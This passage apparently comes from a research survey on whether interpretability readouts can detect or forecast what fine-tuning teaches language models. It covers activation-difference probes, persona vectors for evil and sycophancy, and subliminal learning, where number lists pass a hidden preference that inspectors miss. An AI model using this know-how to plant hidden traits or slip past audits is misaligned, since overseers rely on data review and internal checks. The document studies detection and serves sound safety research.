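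*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its hidden states was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, with wide margins of error. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To compare such predictors with one based on training history, the organisers also planned a baseline that uses data attribution to estimate how far a correct answer depends on memorised training examples. They had not yet built it when they published the proposal.

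## Whether internal readouts reveal or forecast the effects of training

In the Pando experiment, anyone with a model's training examples could have worked out its rule and predicted nearly all its decisions. This isn't possible when a developer keeps the examples secret, and it may not be possible even with public examples if no one can tell from them what a model will learn. In either case, a readout of the model's internal states might supply information missing from the known history.

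### Identifying a secret training topic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether comparing a language model with a fine-tuned copy can reveal what the fine-tuning taught. The study covered 33 copies, all fine-tuned on narrow topics. Twenty had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a game, and one had learned to prefer cats.

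The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning topic. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer hidden state from the other's and averaged the result over all the samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_i \left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

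Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds to the hidden state regardless of the subject.

The researchers turned this list of numbers into words in two main ways. One technique, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words, so the model tends to output the word the inserted state most resembles. For the model that preferred cats, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the kinds of models tested, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning topic. The other technique, steering, adds the difference to the hidden states while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model brought up cats, and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

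An investigating agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and tried to describe what the fine-tuning had taught. A rival agent saw only ordinary replies to the same prompts used for steering. Both could also question the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded their descriptions from 1 to 5, with a 2 for roughly the right topic and higher scores for specific details:

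| Agent | Questions allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readouts | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readouts clearly added information that 50 questions did not reveal. The comparison resembles a test of the predictive increment, since both agents could observe behaviour but only one had internal information. However, the agents had to identify the training topic rather than predict answers to new questions, and someone who already had the training documents would have learned nothing from the readouts.

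Minder and colleagues tested whether the difference affected what the models wrote by removing it. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the same part of the original model's state. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left a constantly active trace that improves predictions on the narrow topic and usually worsens them elsewhere. The researchers regard it as a form of overfitting. The result does not show which weights produce the trace, because changes in any earlier layer could cause the same difference in the middle of the network.

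If the trace comes from training on a single topic, adding other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 samples of web text weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 samples none of the agents averaged a score above 2. In a small Llama model, 4,000 samples made the trace unreadable, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

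Minder and colleagues therefore warn against relying on narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for models that pick up bad behaviour in normal training. An interpretability method that works on the stand-ins may be detecting a by-product of how researchers made them.

### Equal behaviour, unequal traces

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed up this warning with 61 small models. Each had one of three quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any military context. The researchers gave each quirk to models in seven ways and adjusted the training until all the versions showed it about equally often. A readout that responded only to how strongly a model had learned its quirk should have worked about equally well on every version of that quirk.

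The results varied widely with the training method. Models that acquired the quirk during a rerun of the original preference training were among the hardest to read. In preference training, a model learns which of two replies is better. Of the seven methods, this rerun is the closest to how a quirk might arise by accident. A further 96 models learned their quirks from the outputs of other models, which on average made the quirks harder to detect than direct training did. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models.

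Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder for the oracles to detect. Their accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and changed little in four. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of the earlier study, where the trace and the false beliefs faded together in the small Llama model.

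A negative readout is weak evidence that training left no trace. The readouts also worked best when the researchers could subtract the original model's states, and outsiders often don't have that model.

### Forecasting a change of character

In the opposite situation, the training data are available but their effect is unknown. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find one. Researchers instruct the model to display the trait in some replies and to suppress it in others. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference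 between the average hidden states in the two groups:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}.$$

To forecast what a training example will do, researchers compare the reply it contains with the reply that the model would have given anyway. For a prompt $x$, a training reply $y$ and the model's own reply $y'$, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score as

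$$\mathbf{v}^\top\left[\mathbf{a}(x,y) - \mathbf{a}(x,y')\right],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's hidden state for that reply. If the training reply measures 5 along the evil direction and the model's own reply measures 2, the example scores 3. If both measure 5, it scores 0, because training on a reply much like the model's own should change little.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original study showed that persona vectors "predict and control" the changes in personality that narrow fine-tuning produces. Kowal and colleagues tested scores for how much each training example should raise a trait. They ranked the examples by score, removed those at the top or the bottom, and retrained. Each of their four datasets was half harmless and half harmful, with the harmful half containing bad medical advice, objectionable opinions, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics.

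For medical advice and opinions, the persona-vector scores were better than influence functions at picking out the examples that made a model more evil, and they took about an eighth of the time. The scores were much less reliable for the mathematical mistakes, as one might expect, since wrong sums don't resemble evil replies. A method that combined the persona vector with gradients did best on all four datasets, but it uses gradients from a model already trained on the data. The persona-vector score can serve as a forecast because it needs only the original model.

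Ranking examples correctly is easier than predicting how far a trait will move, and a test on real conversations suggests that ranking can still be useful. Training on all the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When Kowal and colleagues kept only the 5% of conversations that measured lowest along the evil direction, the model again reached 67 for instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction that represents compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made a model much easier to attack, while leaving them out preserved its safety.

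These forecasts depend on the original model already having a direction for the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four such directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of the training, although humour barely emerged even by the end. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final form (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one), but adding them to the hidden states of the finished chat model still brought out the trait. The directions were more durable than the attention circuits in *Navigating by Old Maps*, which shifted during fine-tuning.

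This makes it plausible that a direction measured before fine-tuning will still be meaningful afterwards. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering, not forecasting, and a direction that can push a model towards evil replies may not identify training data that would do the same. The direction also formed over billions of tokens of text, so it is not a trace of any particular experience.

### Having a model read the data

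A simpler way to forecast the effect of training data is to have an AI model read the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy, significantly more common.

Leading models did badly when asked directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A more structured system reached 0.801. Its AI auditor searches the dataset and describes any harmful patterns, and a second model rates how consistently the data push towards the fault and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A simple regression combines these two ratings with how often the fault has appeared after other fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it. The final test used held-out datasets and models, and these models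 were all stronger than those used to fit the regression.

This system is effectively a behavioural law, since it uses the content of the data and the model's outputs but not the model's hidden states. Persona vectors should therefore have to outperform a baseline of this kind. Chen, Lee and colleagues did not make this comparison, and outsiders could not make it for GPT-4.1, one of the five models in the final test, because its hidden states are not public. The competing methods in Kowal and colleagues' filtering tests all used internal information. Neither study therefore shows whether a persona vector adds anything to a careful reading of the data.

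Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, did compare an internal forecast with a reading of the data, though they didn't use persona vectors. They averaged the hidden states that a model produced while processing the training examples, added this average to its hidden states while it answered questions, and recorded how its answers changed. The datasets were meant to instil a preference for pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City without mentioning them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite:

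| Target | Before training | After training | Internal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

GPT-4o read the same data and detected none of the four biases. This result was almost certain, because people and language models had already removed anything that looked related to the targets. The internal forecast got the direction of change right for three targets, but badly underestimated the change for Reagan.

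It was also less of a forecast than it appears, because Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added average and reported the one that gave the best result. In a version that used only four of the Reagan examples, strengths of 1, 2 and 3 gave forecasts of 15.6%, 17.6% and 0%. Someone who didn't know the outcome would have had no obvious way to choose a strength.

The failure for New York probably had little to do with the hidden bias, since training on unbiased data also lowered that preference, to 0.8%. A behavioural measurement might have given some warning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that animal preferences with higher starting probabilities fluctuated more during fine-tuning on unbiased data, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. New York had by far the highest starting probability of the four targets, but this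 pattern would not have predicted the direction of the change.

### A preference that passes through numbers

The datasets in that comparison were based on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue short lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on those lists. Afterwards the student names owls when someone asks about animals, although people and AI judges who examine the lists find little or no sign of the preference.

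A short calculation shows why it helps for the two models to start from the same weights. Suppose that one small training step gave the teacher its preference by changing its weights by $a$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs for number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs for those prompts then differ from the original model's by about $Ja$. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step towards matching these outputs moves in the direction $J^\top J a$, and

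$$a \cdot (J^\top J a) = \lVert Ja \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its preference.

For example, suppose a memory with two weights starts at $(0,0)$, with the cue $(1,1)$ for owls and $(1,0)$ for numbers. The teacher's weights move to $(1,1)$, which raises its output for owls from 0 to 2 and its output for numbers from 0 to 1. A student that learns to return 1 for numbers ends at $(1,0)$, so its output for owls rises to 1. In an unrelated model, the cue for owls might be $(-1,1)$, and the same training on numbers would lower the output for owls to −1.

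Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that it is not. They trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with control students, which learned from unbiased numbers. For the small Pythia models, the table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain in its probability among those students:

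| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference can thus pass between unrelated models, but with number lists it passes mainly when the teacher and student share a starting model. When the students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, those that shared its starting model had no consistent advantage. The signal was also less hidden in that case, because the probabilities included those of animal names. Removing these names from the training sharply reduced the transfer.

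Part of the signal in the lists is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues took lists from an unbiased Pythia model and replaced the numbers with random ones, drawn at the frequencies the biased teacher used. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, though only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. A law based on the text alone could therefore use these frequencies, but they don't reveal which animal the student will come to prefer.

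Readouts taken after training can reveal what is hidden in the training text. The cat model that Minder and colleagues examined had learned its preference from numbers, and the agent with readouts identified that preference without asking any questions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) biased a teacher model by adding a vector to its hidden states at certain layers. Part of that vector then appeared in the student's hidden states at the same layers.

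### Counting the starting point as history

A defender of behavioural laws can reply that the training history includes the starting weights and the instruction to the teacher. "A student that learns from the number lists of a biased copy of itself will acquire the bias" is a law about observable things, and people can use it without examining any weights. This reply seems right. Subliminal learning, like the number lists that made Qwen answer in German, is a counterexample to laws based only on the visible content of the data, but not to behavioural laws in general.

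Tang and colleagues found a fairly precise law of this kind. They saved Pythia models at 13 points in pretraining and tested all 169 pairings of teacher and student within each model. The transfer from teacher $i$ to student $j$ was roughly $t_i s_j$, where $t_i$ measures how well the teacher passes on a preference and $s_j$ measures how readily the student acquires it. With a correction for how close together the two points were, this explained 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out pairings. The law needs only about 26 numbers, all estimated from observed transfers.

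They also tested an internal predictor, which was whether a steering vector from the teacher would produce the bias in the student. It correlated strongly with transfer between copies of the same model. But they could no longer detect an association after they controlled for how strongly the teacher itself expressed the preference, which a few prompts can measure.

The reply works less well for a model that nobody has tested. Nobody can tell from a new starting model's name how it connects numbers with animals. A law could include the starting weights, but using them would require calculating what they do, and the law would no longer be limited to what an outsider can observe. The origin of a dataset may also be unknown. Someone who finds a file of number lists online can't look up which model wrote them or what instructions it had.

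Even a teacher's behaviour can fail to show how much of a preference it will pass on to its students. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents that stated the preference at either the beginning or the end. The two groups of teachers expressed the preference about equally strongly, but those trained on documents that began with it passed on much less of it to their students. The groups could have been told apart from a record of the documents, and perhaps from a readout of the teachers' hidden states, but not by asking the teachers about their favourite animal.
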